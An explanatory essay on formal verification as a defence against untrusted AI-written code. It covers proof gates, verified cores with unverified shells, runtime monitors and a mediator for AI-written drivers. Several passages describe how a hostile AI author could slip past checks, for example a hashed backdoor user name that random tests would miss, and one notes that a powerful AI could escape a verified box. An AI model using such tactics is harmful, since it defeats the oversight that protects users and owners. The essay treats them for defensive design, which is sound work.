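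Programmers already use partial specifications every day. Rust's compiler, for example, enforces ownership rules that prevent memory errors in the safe part of the language, whatever else the program does. Galois counts a test case as a partial specification too, limited to one input, and thinks tests are popular because they are immediately useful and take developers little effort.

The properties in the table all forbid something, so a program that does nothing would satisfy them all. The pharmacist will notice a program that does nothing, or a confusing screen, but a secret copy of the data is much harder to notice, so it makes sense to focus the specification on harms that users can't see. An untrusted author could still write a program that sends the wrong data to a listed address. To deal with that, the owner needs either a stronger specification or a monitor.

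### Proofs about the physical world

Partial specifications are also central to a dispute about how far verification can make AI safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for software and for physical systems such as drones and DNA synthesis machines. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such strong guarantees will not arrive in the near term.

Dickson's main premise is that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the world also requires an accurate model of the relevant part of the world and accurate initial data. Dickson argues that nobody has either for the most serious threats. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the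 same proposals, estimates that the necessary progress in microbiology would take about a thousand years.

A proof about software can leave most of a space mission's risk in place. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% chance of failure to roughly 40%.

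The best reply to Dickson is that many of the proposals are narrower than the ones he attacks. A commenter on the article pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine only has to compare sequences with a list, so nobody has to simulate a body. This is a partial specification, and it doesn't cover newly invented pathogens, which won't be on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote of designs that are provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection to that claim stands.

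Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers already build reliable things from models. There are about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers have precise design rules and know when they apply. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI. This would be useful, but the proof would show only that the design follows the rules. Confidence in the rules comes from experiments and earlier bridges.

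Omohundro also argues that a proof about a physical system doesn't always need a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring. If m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting position and v the speed, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. The bound covers all future time, although it assumes an ideal spring that nobody pushes. Critics replied that no such simple law is known for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thinks people can still prove that they stay within set limits.

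Dickson also points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the design in its proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. This is a serious problem for hardware, but a proof gate for software largely avoids it because the gate releases exactly the program it has checked. However, users of a chatbot on someone else's server can't confirm what is running there.

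### The halting problem and design for verification

A more theoretical objection starts from the halting problem. No program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Similar results apply to most other questions about what programs do. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, Pressler (2016) reviewed these results and others on how much computation verification needs, and concluded that the difficulty is essential, so no tool will make correct software easy to write.

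Omohundro answers that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design a system so that its safety has a manageable proof and reject designs that have none. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, makes the same point with a program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, is false. Proving this program safe means proving the conjecture, but no sensible reviewer would accept such code.

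This answers the halting problem well, but it answers Pressler's point about the effort proofs require less completely, since a useful program may have no easy proof. Tegmark suggested one way around this in a talk. In his example, a neural network had learned to add numbers, an automatic tool extracted its method as Python code, and Dafny verified that the code adds any numbers correctly. But addition has an obvious specification, unlike most of what people want from a large model.

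Design for verification also works only for things people can design to be simpler, such as programs, and not for a doctor's patients. Software has hard cases too. A participant in the discussion of Omohundro's reply described how a program's series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Proving that the program never does this would require a description of every system it might contact. A proof that it contacts only listed addresses makes the problem much smaller, but doesn't solve it for the systems on the list.

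### Verification as one layer

Dougherty's position is between Omohundro's and Dickson's. He thinks a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world, and that it can miss side channels, such as leaks through running time. He therefore treats verification as one of several layers of defence.

He would also rather verify the software that society depends on, such as SSH (used to log in to remote computers), than try to prove that an AI itself is safe. He thinks attempts to prove facts about even toy neural networks have required too many resources to extend to real ones. He would let an AI affect the world only through code proven to meet people's specifications, which is essentially a proof gate.

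Omohundro wants more than this because a strong enough adversary may find a way through every layer. Dougherty concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably escape from a formally verified box. He is betting that AI systems will become very good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, which would leave time to strengthen a lot of infrastructure. Neither can show which will come first, but verifying SSH would be worthwhile in either case.

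### Software near the user

Keles makes a different objection, which applies even if every model of the world is accurate. Programmers manage complexity by building layers, and the layers closest to the machine have the clearest mathematical descriptions. Keles argues that software closer to the user has no single notion of correctness. People can prove particular properties of such software, but not that it is correct.

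The main reply is that people can learn to specify more of a task. Galois notes that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only because researchers spent half a century working out how, and hopes that better tools will make writing specifications as accessible as programming. But developers can't use new notation to determine what a user finds pleasant. Either way, Keles' conclusion holds up well: people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved.

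That advice has become more important because proofs now take little effort to produce. When verification took years, readers could reasonably assume that researchers had not spent that time proving something trivial, and other experts reviewed the result. Keles estimates that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can review.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

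The proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in October and November 2026 settled part of the dispute. Omohundro had correctly expected AI to produce proofs quickly and with few resources, and had passed on a forecast that models would reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. Developers had not designed the 123 libraries for verification, so the results went further than his answer to the halting problem required.

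The results also count against *The Industrialization of Noise*, in which DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate the case they helped make in the 1979 paper. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems, which is no longer tenable, at least for software. They also object that an unreadable proof teaches nobody anything. That is a reasonable complaint about mathematics, but the user of a compression library wants it not to crash and doesn't need to learn from the proof.

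Their argument about definitions is stronger. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

V − E + F = 2

Euler's formula for polyhedra, vertices − edges + faces = 2, holds for a cube, but the left side equals 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition of a polyhedron that did. A faster prover doesn't remove the need to find the right definition.

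Dickson predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with models of the world, and the evidence so far supports this. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which language models described existing software in TLA+, a formal notation for system designs. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe a program that keeps copies of data consistent, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from the original paper on the method. The models could have checked their answers against the source code, and a description of a human body is far harder to check.

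None of the 2026 proofs needed a model of a patient or a virus, and the programs they cover are close to the kinds that Galois had listed as easy to specify. Galois expects that as proofs become easier to produce, they will spread quickly through all such software and then stop, because even Claude can't tell people what they should want a program to do.

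## Splitting a program into a verified core and an unverified shell

Many programs combine parts that people can specify with parts that they can't. A payment service, for example, has clear rules for account balances but not for web pages. Developers can split such a program into a verified core, which is proved to meet its specification, and an unverified shell, which is all the remaining code, including the web pages and network connections. If everything that could cause serious harm is in the core, an untrusted model can write the shell without proofs, because mistakes there can do only limited damage.

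### Drawing the line

The line should depend on what could go wrong, and not on which code is easiest to prove. A developer can find it in four steps:

1. List the harms that matter most.
2. For each harm, find the stored data and the operations that could cause it.
3. Put that data and those operations in the core, and prove that they follow the rules.
4. Let the shell reach them only by sending requests, which the core may refuse.

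Suppose that customers of a payment service keep money in accounts, pay each other, and move money to and from their banks. Lorica gives two examples of what a specification for a payment system might say: money can't disappear during a transfer, and the system can't charge the same transaction twice. With a few more harms, the list could look like this:

| Harm | What can cause it | Where it belongs |
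|---|---|---|
| Money appears or disappears | Changes to balances | Core |
| A balance falls below zero | Changes to balances | Core |
| The service pays the same bill twice | Repeated payment instructions | The core issues each instruction, and the shell delivers it |
| A customer can't find the right button | Page design | Shell |

The shell reads requests from customers' browsers, draws the pages and carries messages to and from the bank. It can request balances, because it has to display them, but it can't change them.

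The fourth step requires a real barrier. If both parts run in the same process, code in the shell may be able to overwrite the balances in memory. The proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes that only the core changes the balances. The core should therefore run as a separate process, and only the core should have the password for the database of balances.

### The core's contract

In Dafny, the contract for a payment between two customers could be:

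```dafny
function Total(b: seq<nat>): nat {
  if |b| == 0 then 0 else b[0] + Total(b[1..])
}

method Transfer(before: seq<nat>, payer: int, payee: int, amount: int)
    returns (after: seq<nat>, ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> 0 <= payer < |before| && 0 <= payee < |before|
               && payer != payee && 0 < amount <= before[payer]
  ensures ok ==> after == before[payer := before[payer] - amount]
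                                [payee := before[payee] + amount]
  ensures !ok ==> after == before
  ensures Total(after) == Total(before)
```

The lists `before` and `after` hold the account balances before and after the method runs. The core stores the balances itself, so the shell supplies only the payer, the payee and the amount. `before[k := v]` means the list `before` with v at position k, and `<==>` means "exactly when". A `nat` is a non-negative whole number, so Dafny rejects any program that could leave an account below zero.

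The contract has no `requires` line because an unverified shell might not satisfy a precondition. The core therefore accepts any three integers and checks them itself. The amount is an `int` because declaring it as a `nat` would add a hidden precondition. Dafny checks that a `nat` is not negative during verification, but not when outside code calls the compiled program. With a `nat`, a shell could therefore transfer −30 from Anna to Ben, which would take 30 from Ben.

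The last line of the contract says that money is conserved. Its proof uses a fact about lists, which the author can prove by induction:

Total(b[k := v]) = Total(b) − b[k] + v

The first change to the list lowers the total by the amount. The second raises it by the same amount, provided the first left the payee's entry unchanged, which is true only if the payer and the payee are different. If Anna has 100 and pays 30 to herself, the first change sets her balance to 70 and the second sets it to 100 + 30 = 130, so she gains 30. Without the condition `payer != payee`, Dafny can't prove that the total stays the same, and the failed proof exposes the bug.

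Conservation and non-negative balances alone are not enough. If Anna, Ben and Carl have [100, 50, 0], a program that answers every request by giving everything to Carl produces [0, 0, 150]. The total is unchanged and no balance is negative. The second `ensures` line rules this out by stating exactly which two balances change.

### What a hostile shell can still do

Now suppose the shell's author is hostile and works with Carl. The shell can call the core to transfer 100 from Anna to Carl. Anna has the money, so the core makes the transfer, and the balances become [0, 50, 100]. This satisfies every line of the contract, even though Anna never asked for the payment.

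The core can prevent this by requiring a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anna's phone holds her key and signs each request, and the core rejects any transfer from her account without her signature. The shell then can't forge her requests. It could still deliver a real one twice, so each request also needs a unique number, and the core has to record the numbers already used.

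Deposits need the same protection. When money arrives from a bank, the core has to raise one balance without lowering another, so conservation within the core can't show whether the deposit is real. If the core accepted the shell's deposit reports without checking them, Carl could have any balance he liked. The bank therefore has to sign and number its messages too. The core also signs each instruction to the bank, and the bank carries out each one only once.

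| What the shell does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Asks for more than the payer has | The contract above |
| Invents a payment | The payer's signature |
| Repeats a genuine payment | A unique number, which the core accepts once |
| Invents a deposit | The bank's signature |
| Reports a false result to the customer | A signed receipt that the customer's phone checks |
| Drops a request | Nothing, but the missing receipt reveals it |

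A false report from the shell can cost a user money even if the core never makes a mistake. Suppose Anna pays Ben 30, and the shell reports that the payment failed. She signs a new request, so Ben receives 60 through two valid payments. A receipt signed by the core would help, but only if software outside the shell checks it and shows her the result.

The same problem affects signatures. If the shell draws the confirmation page, it can display "Pay Ben 30" while sending her phone "Pay Carl 100" to sign. The phone itself has to display the payee and the amount, using code that the shell's author did not write.

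These checks make the core larger, because it now has to decode requests and verify signatures. Any part of that code without a proof becomes part of the trusted base. The shell can still leak whatever it is allowed to see, including the balances it displays. The core can limit this by giving the shell only the records the current page needs, and only for a customer who has signed in. A monitor should watch the shell's outgoing connections.

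### Cedar: a proved model beside the program

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a related design for Cedar, a language for access rules. An application keeps its rules in Cedar and checks each sensitive operation with Cedar's engine before performing it. In a to-do application, one rule might permit people to do anything with their own lists, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. The engine allows a request exactly when at least one permitting rule applies and no forbidding rule does. The payment service could use Cedar to determine whether an employee may pay from a company's account, but the service would still have to call the engine and enforce its decision.

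As Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024), AWS wrote the engine twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, with proofs that, for example, a rule forbidding a request always overrides rules allowing it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Customers run the other version, a 15,693-line Rust program, which is faster to develop and gives better error messages. Random tests give both versions the same rules, data and requests and compare the answers.

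Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. One of these could make the validator run forever, but only on inputs so rare that random tests had missed it. Tests found another 21 bugs, ten of them by comparing the Rust program with the model. When the two disagree, the mistake can be in either one. In one case the Rust program accepted internet addresses with octal numbers, which the model rejected. In another, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid address.

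De Moura's *Lean* (2026) reports that by April 2026 AWS was running about 100 million comparisons every night, and that it released a version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests were up to date.

The proofs are still about the model, and only tests link the model to the program that customers run. Those tests missed a mistake in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that decides, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. This weakness would be more serious if an untrusted AI wrote the Rust program, because a hostile author could make the engine allow every request from one particular 20-letter user name. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such names, so at 100 million random names a night, the tests would need more than 10²⁰ nights for an even chance of finding it. Test tools that observe which code runs can sometimes work out a name letter by letter, but the author could prevent that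 by storing only a cryptographic hash of the name. Cedar's method works well against honest mistakes, but protecting against a hostile author requires a proof that covers the program that actually runs.

### Proving the code that runs

In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues considered using the Lean code itself but decided against it because few developers know Lean, it has few libraries, and engineers would have had to debug the C code that Lean generates. The Lean model was fast enough, answering a typical test request in 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust program. They also decided against proving the Rust program correct, because the available tools could handle only some kinds of Rust code.

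Another AWS team did put verified code into service. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how the team replaced an authorization engine written in Java. They found it more effective to write a new engine in Dafny than to prove the old one correct. The work took four years. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it was three times as fast as the old one.

Tools for Rust have since improved. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) used Aeneas, one of the tools that Disselkoen and colleagues ruled out, to translate Rust code into Lean and prove properties of it. His program manages leases, which are locks that expire, so that several computers can agree on which of them may do a job. The core contains the lease algorithm and performs no input or output, while a separate part accesses the database. The proofs show that the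 core never stops with an internal error and that it handles time correctly. Another proof, about a model of the protocol, shows that two computers never both hold a lease that they treat as valid. Brooker estimates that the work took three hours of his time and a day of an AI agent's, and he has not read any of the implementation.

Brooker also designed the border to be hard to misuse. A program might check that it holds the lease, pause for a minute, and then write to the database after another computer has taken over. His library offers a fenced write, which the database applies only if the writer still holds the lease at that moment. As with signed payments, the check takes place where the effect happens, so the calling code can't skip it.

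The proofs assume that Aeneas translates the code faithfully and that the database behaves as the specification describes. Brooker tests the program with simulated crashes and delays, but these tests use a simulated database that follows the same description, so they can't reveal whether the real database behaves differently.

Lynx, a tool for programs in Erlang and Elixir, also avoids a separate model. In *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, Valim (2026) points out that a model may stop matching the code as developers change it. With Lynx, developers write properties in Erlang or Elixir and prove in Lean that the code itself satisfies them. One such proof shows that Erlang's library for JSON, a common data format, recovers the original data when it reads back what it wrote.

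### Web applications with proofs

RealWorld is a blogging site that developers build in different languages for comparison. It has official tests. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version written entirely in Lean, mostly by Claude Code. Only some of the code has proofs. The server code has 1,033 lines, fewer than the TypeScript, Go and C# versions in the comparison.

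| Part | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Inserting users' text into pages | Theorems in the HTML library |
| Matching links to pages | Theorems in the routing library |
| The site's behaviour as a whole | The official tests for the website and its programming interface |
| The database and password hashing | No proof in Lean, because both use C code |

Paul Butcher wrote ten of the eleven libraries that the site uses, and *Formally verified CRUD*, an article on his website, explains some of the theorems. One prevents a common attack in which someone posts a comment containing code that then runs in other readers' browsers. For every string s and every character c in escape(s),

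c ≠ '<' and c ≠ '>' and c ≠ '"'

Without these characters, a comment can't start an HTML tag or end a quoted attribute. An `escape` function that always returned an empty string would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem is only a partial specification. The theorem also helps only if the library calls `escape` everywhere it should. Butcher says other theorems cover this.

The RealWorld site shows a delete button only to a comment's author. Hiding the button would not by itself stop other people from deleting the comment, because anyone can send a delete request without it. The website and the programming interface therefore share a service layer that applies the same rules to every request. In a payment service, the verified core would take the place of this layer.

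Butcher has also built a larger to-do application, with sign-in and an AI assistant, which he describes in *A complete production webapp in Lean*. One of its theorems, which is very close to a core's contract, is that an AI agent whose access token doesn't include write permission can't reach any tool that changes anything, whatever it tries. Another concerns what the shell may reveal. If the application refuses a sign-in, its answer never depends on who owns the email address, so a stranger can't use it to find out who has an account.

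Developers can also keep an ordinary web interface and prove only the code beneath it. Midspiral develops dafny-replay, which keeps an application's state in a verified Dafny core under an interface written with React, a widely used JavaScript library. A React developer with no expertise in formal verification used it to build a small working application. A payment service would have to run such a core on the server, because customers control their own browsers and could change any balance stored there.

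### Proving whichever parts succeed

Some systems assign each component to the core or the shell according to whether verification succeeds. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes a system that divides a request into components and tries to write and verify each one in Dafny. If verification succeeds, the system translates the component into Python. If it fails, a model writes the component directly in Python, and the package marks it as unverified and warns anyone who calls it. On three sets of programming exercises, the main component passed verification for 95%, 70% and 85% of the problems.

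The labels are useful because they show which parts have proofs. But a proof is most likely to fail on difficult code, which may well be the most dangerous. In the payment service, VCG might verify the code that formats dates and leave `Transfer` with a warning. The owner should decide in advance which components belong to the core and refuse to release the program if any of their proofs fail.

Components marked as verified still need checking. An audit of VCG found that about 27% of the proofs Dafny accepted were not bound to a specification. Emergence AI then added a check that rejects such proofs.

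On most of the exercises, VCG's programs passed the tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than programs the same model wrote in a single attempt without proofs. Emergence AI attributes this mainly to specifications that did not match the problem, and partly to the model having seen the exercises in training. The owner of a split program can avoid much of this drop by asking for proofs only in the core.

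### Where verified systems fail

Evidence from older systems supports the split but also shows that the border needs particular care. In 2011, researchers tested the verified compiler CompCert with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end. For example, C treats −1 ≤ (1 && x) as true for every x, but the compiled program could return false. All the other compilers in the study had bugs in the stages that CompCert verifies. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to more of the front end.

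For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Their search included the proved protocols.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
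| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

The connecting code and other interface parts typically had only a few hundred lines. Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of the nine arose in code that Verdi generated from a verified function. The function used too much memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

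Several of the bugs would be serious in a payment service:

| Bug | Same mistake in a payment service |
|---|---|
| Verdi separated commands with line breaks but allowed line breaks inside a command, so one request could contain two | A customer hides a second payment in the note attached to the first |
| Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice | One payment goes through twice |
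| Verdi deleted its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk | A crash at the wrong moment erases the balances |
| IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once | The gate accepts a core that pays twice |

IronFleet's program handled repeated requests correctly. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. An untrusted model could have delivered the altered version instead. IronFleet's developers said they already knew that the specification left out the handling of repeated requests, and that they had not understood the guarantee to cover it.

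Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but it is striking that none of the bugs were in the protocols, since Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs even in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three prototypes and no bugs in its connecting code. This suggests that developers should keep the connecting code small and extend the proofs to the code that reads and writes messages, since communication caused five of the eleven bugs in connecting code.

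The rest of the border needs tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that simulates faults by repeating and reordering network packets, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors. The tool and some tests for the specification and the verifier together detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The payment service could use the same approach, for example by delivering every bank message twice and interrupting the core each time it saves a balance.

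### The same pattern in 2026

The verified compression program lean-zip failed in a similar place. The file that crashed it lists its compressed data as several exabytes long. The unproved code that reads archive headers requested that much memory without checking the figure, whereas the ordinary `unzip` first compares it with the size of the file. The test described on kirancodes.me used the code with all theorems and documentation removed, so that signs of verification wouldn't lead Claude to give up looking for bugs. Claude ran 16 test programs in parallel for about 19 hours and found no bugs in the part with proofs.

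Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, looks back on nine years of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different machines. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, which makes up just over 1% of the library.

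Bhargavan wrote this in response to criticism of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen. The thirteen vulnerabilities that Kobeissi discusses are in libcrux and a related library. One of the nine in unproved code came from mishandling the order in which different machines store bytes, and it caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging protocol. Bhargavan acknowledged recent bugs in libcrux's unverified code but said nobody had found any in the verified code.

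Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), and the latest version of Kobeissi's paper lists four mistakes in specifications and proofs. Three concern a method for agreeing on secret keys, and include a wrong constant and a missing step in the calculation. The fourth is a wrong definition of multiplication in a signature method. Other proofs assumed this definition without checking it, so they don't establish their stated results. Bhargavan's statement was about code, which can be right even when its specification is wrong. But users rely on the specification to know what the proof guarantees, so these mistakes matter even if the code is right.

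Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of an AWS cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differ significantly in how clearly they document which code has proofs and whether they rerun those proofs automatically. Bhargavan says every change to Cryspen's code must now pass verification again, and anyone adding code must state which parts of it are verified.

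## Watching and limiting the unverified part

The shell of the payment service has no proof, so it may contain any flaw that its author introduced, by accident or on purpose. The service's owner can still monitor what the shell does and block some of its actions. When a monitor checks a running program against a formal rule, computer scientists call it runtime verification. The monitor checks only the current run, so nobody has to prove anything about all possible runs. Security engineers have long monitored and restricted untrusted programs, and research on AI control extends this approach to AI by proposing ways to use a model while assuming that it is trying to cause harm.

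### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A trace is the sequence of actions a program takes in one run, such as reading a file or sending a message. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which rules a monitor can enforce if it intercepts each action before it happens and either allows it or stops the program.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor for it needs only two states:

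| State | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change state | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

This rule is a safety property, which means every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

"Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property. Even if a customer has waited for a year, the service could still arrive tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the program would only ensure that the service never arrives. A monitor can enforce the weaker rule that after a payment the program may do nothing except provide the service, but a program that halts after the payment also satisfies that rule.

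A single trace does not show whether a program's output reveals a secret, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The owner can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on messages after reading a file. This keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks harmless ones.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too, because a monitor can't stop everything it observes. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

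- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and refusing logins.
- The program must answer every request within three time units. After three ticks without an answer, the program has not yet broken the rule. The fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

A monitor for the second rule can still report the violation.

Schneider also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system. The rule about files works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's memory, or it could reset the state to "no file read yet".

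### Alarms and blocks

An alarm after the fact is enough if someone can undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. A payment to a stranger or a leaked password calls for a monitor that acts first. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a system that attaches monitors to AI agents. Some of its connections only report what happened, while others hold an operation until the monitors have decided. Ferrando gives four conditions under which holding operations prevents every violation:

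1. Every effect passes through a point where the system can hold it.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so each decision takes account of everything that has actually happened.
3. At least one mandatory monitor rejects any effect that would break the rule.
4. If a monitor rejects an operation or fails to answer, the operation does not run.

The proof is a short induction. At the start nothing has happened, so the rule holds. A blocked operation has no effect, and after an operation that the monitors release, the history still follows the rule.

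If work should continue after a monitor blocks a request, the monitor has to check each new request against a history of completed effects only, because a blocked attempt changes nothing outside the program. Suppose the history also includes blocked attempts, and the rule is "no unapproved request ever occurs". One blocked attempt then breaks the rule permanently, and the monitor will reject every later request, including harmless ones. The owner may want that in some cases.

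Ferrando tested two monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent was allowed to make a repair only after a recent approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the system). It was allowed to send reports only to listed addresses, and the reports were not allowed to contain secrets. One monitor checked the order of events and a label marking each report as secret or not. The other checked the address and text of each report. A script made 34 requests, six of them unsafe.

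| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that ran | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Order of events | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Content of reports | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The first monitor missed a report to an unlisted address and a secret report with the wrong label. The second missed two repairs, one without approval and one whose approval was too old. Ferrando chose the requests to show how the monitors complement each other, so the zeros are not an estimate of how often the monitors would succeed with a real agent.

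In a second test, the monitor made errors when it received incomplete information. When Ferrando removed the labels that link events to incidents, the monitor let through a report about one incident because of an approval for another. It also blocked both legitimate reports when it received only some of the events, because it had no record of any approval.

The delay is small for most purposes. With monitors that respond immediately, one added about 0.3 milliseconds to an operation, and eight together added about 0.9 milliseconds.

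### The case against relying on proof alone

A device driver is the program through which an operating system controls a disk, a network card or other hardware. One wrong command can overwrite data for good. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, consider drivers that an AI writes, and rewrites for each machine, when the AI may be hostile. They argue that a proof keeps such a machine safe only under four assumptions:

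- The AI delivers a checkable proof with every new version.
- The model of the hardware is complete and correct.
- The tools that turn the verified program into an executable are trustworthy.
- The driver that runs is the one that the proof is about.

In their view, all four assumptions fail in this setting. A hostile AI doesn't have to prove anything, and no model of real hardware is ever complete. Few compilers have proofs, and engineers rarely link newly generated machine code to a proof. When one of the assumptions is false, the proof doesn't reveal it, and the driver can do irreversible damage.

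A proof gate can already deal with three of these points. It rejects a driver that comes without a proof, it releases exactly the program it checked, and it can require proofs about machine code. The incomplete model of the hardware is the serious problem, because a gate can't detect when the device behaves differently from its description.

Hu and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a system verified down to a trustworthy model of the machine would need no further protection. They also expect proofs to remain useful where people can get them, because a verified driver would usually propose the right command. But they want safety to depend on a check made when the command is about to reach the device.

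### A mediator for AI-written drivers

In their design, the AI's driver only plans, and only the mediator, a fixed program written by people, can send commands to the device. The driver can't access the kernel or the device's registers. It also can't use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's memory by itself.

When the operating system's kernel wants to write to a disk, it sends its request to the mediator, which passes it to the driver. Four steps follow:

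1. The driver observes. It asks for the information that the specification lets it see, such as which places in the device's queue are free. The mediator adds a token that the driver can't forge. The token expires after a while and ties the driver's plan to this request and this observation.
2. The driver proposes. It submits one command together with the token, and the mediator treats every part of the command as possibly false.
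3. The mediator validates. It takes a lock so that nothing else changes in the meantime, and rejects a token that is used, expired or out of date. It then checks the command against the specification and its own copy of the kernel's request. The token is now spent, whatever the result.
4. The mediator commits. If the command passed, the mediator carries it out, reads the device's actual response, records it and reports it to the kernel. If the command failed, nothing reaches the device.

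Suppose the kernel asks for eight blocks of data, from a memory area called B, to go to disk blocks 100 to 107. The driver proposes the following command:

| Part of the command | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Passes |
| First disk block | 100 | 200 | Fails |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Passes |
| Source in memory | B | B | Passes |
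| Place in the queue | Driver's choice | A free place | Passes |

The mediator rejects the command because 100 and 200 differ. Without it, the driver would have destroyed whatever was in blocks 200 to 207.

Other defences would miss this error. Many computers have hardware that limits which memory a device can use, but it wouldn't stop this command, which uses the right memory. Tests would miss the error if none of them used the block number that triggers it. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the device would also let the command through, because 200 is a valid block number.

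Williams, Reynolds and colleagues had already built a monitor of that last kind in *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (2008). They ran untrusted drivers without special privileges in the Nexus operating system and checked the drivers' behaviour against a safety specification. The drivers' performance was comparable to that of ordinary trusted drivers, and the extra processor load was acceptable for most applications. Hu and colleagues add the comparison with the kernel's request.

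Their intended guarantee is that everything the mediator carries out is the beginning of some trace that the specification allows. This is a safety property, so it has the limits that Schneider described. A hostile driver can stop the disk from working by proposing no commands, and it can always propose the worst command that the specification permits. The guarantee does not cover secrets that leak through timing, or mistakes in the specification, which the mediator would enforce.

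The trusted base includes the mediator, its specification and the code that sends the mediator's commands to the device. Hu and colleagues do not claim that this base is smaller than the one a proof needs. The advantage is that this base stays the same when the AI writes a new driver, whereas each new driver would need a new proof.

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* is a position paper. Nobody has implemented this mediator, proved anything formal about it or measured its speed. Hu and colleagues leave open how large it would have to be compared with the driver, how much the lock would slow the disk, and how often a plan would go out of date before the mediator checked it. The speed results from Nexus are encouraging, but the monitor there checked less.

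### Six conditions for mediation

A mediator also can't protect every kind of program. Hu and colleagues give six conditions and compare a disk driver, which can meet them, with a file system (the software that organises a disk into files and folders).

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows by itself which operation it belongs to | A driver's command names its operation, but a change to one disk block could come from creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
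| Spec-input observability | The mediator can see everything that the rule depends on | Whether a user may create a folder depends on permissions, which a write to a disk block does not include |
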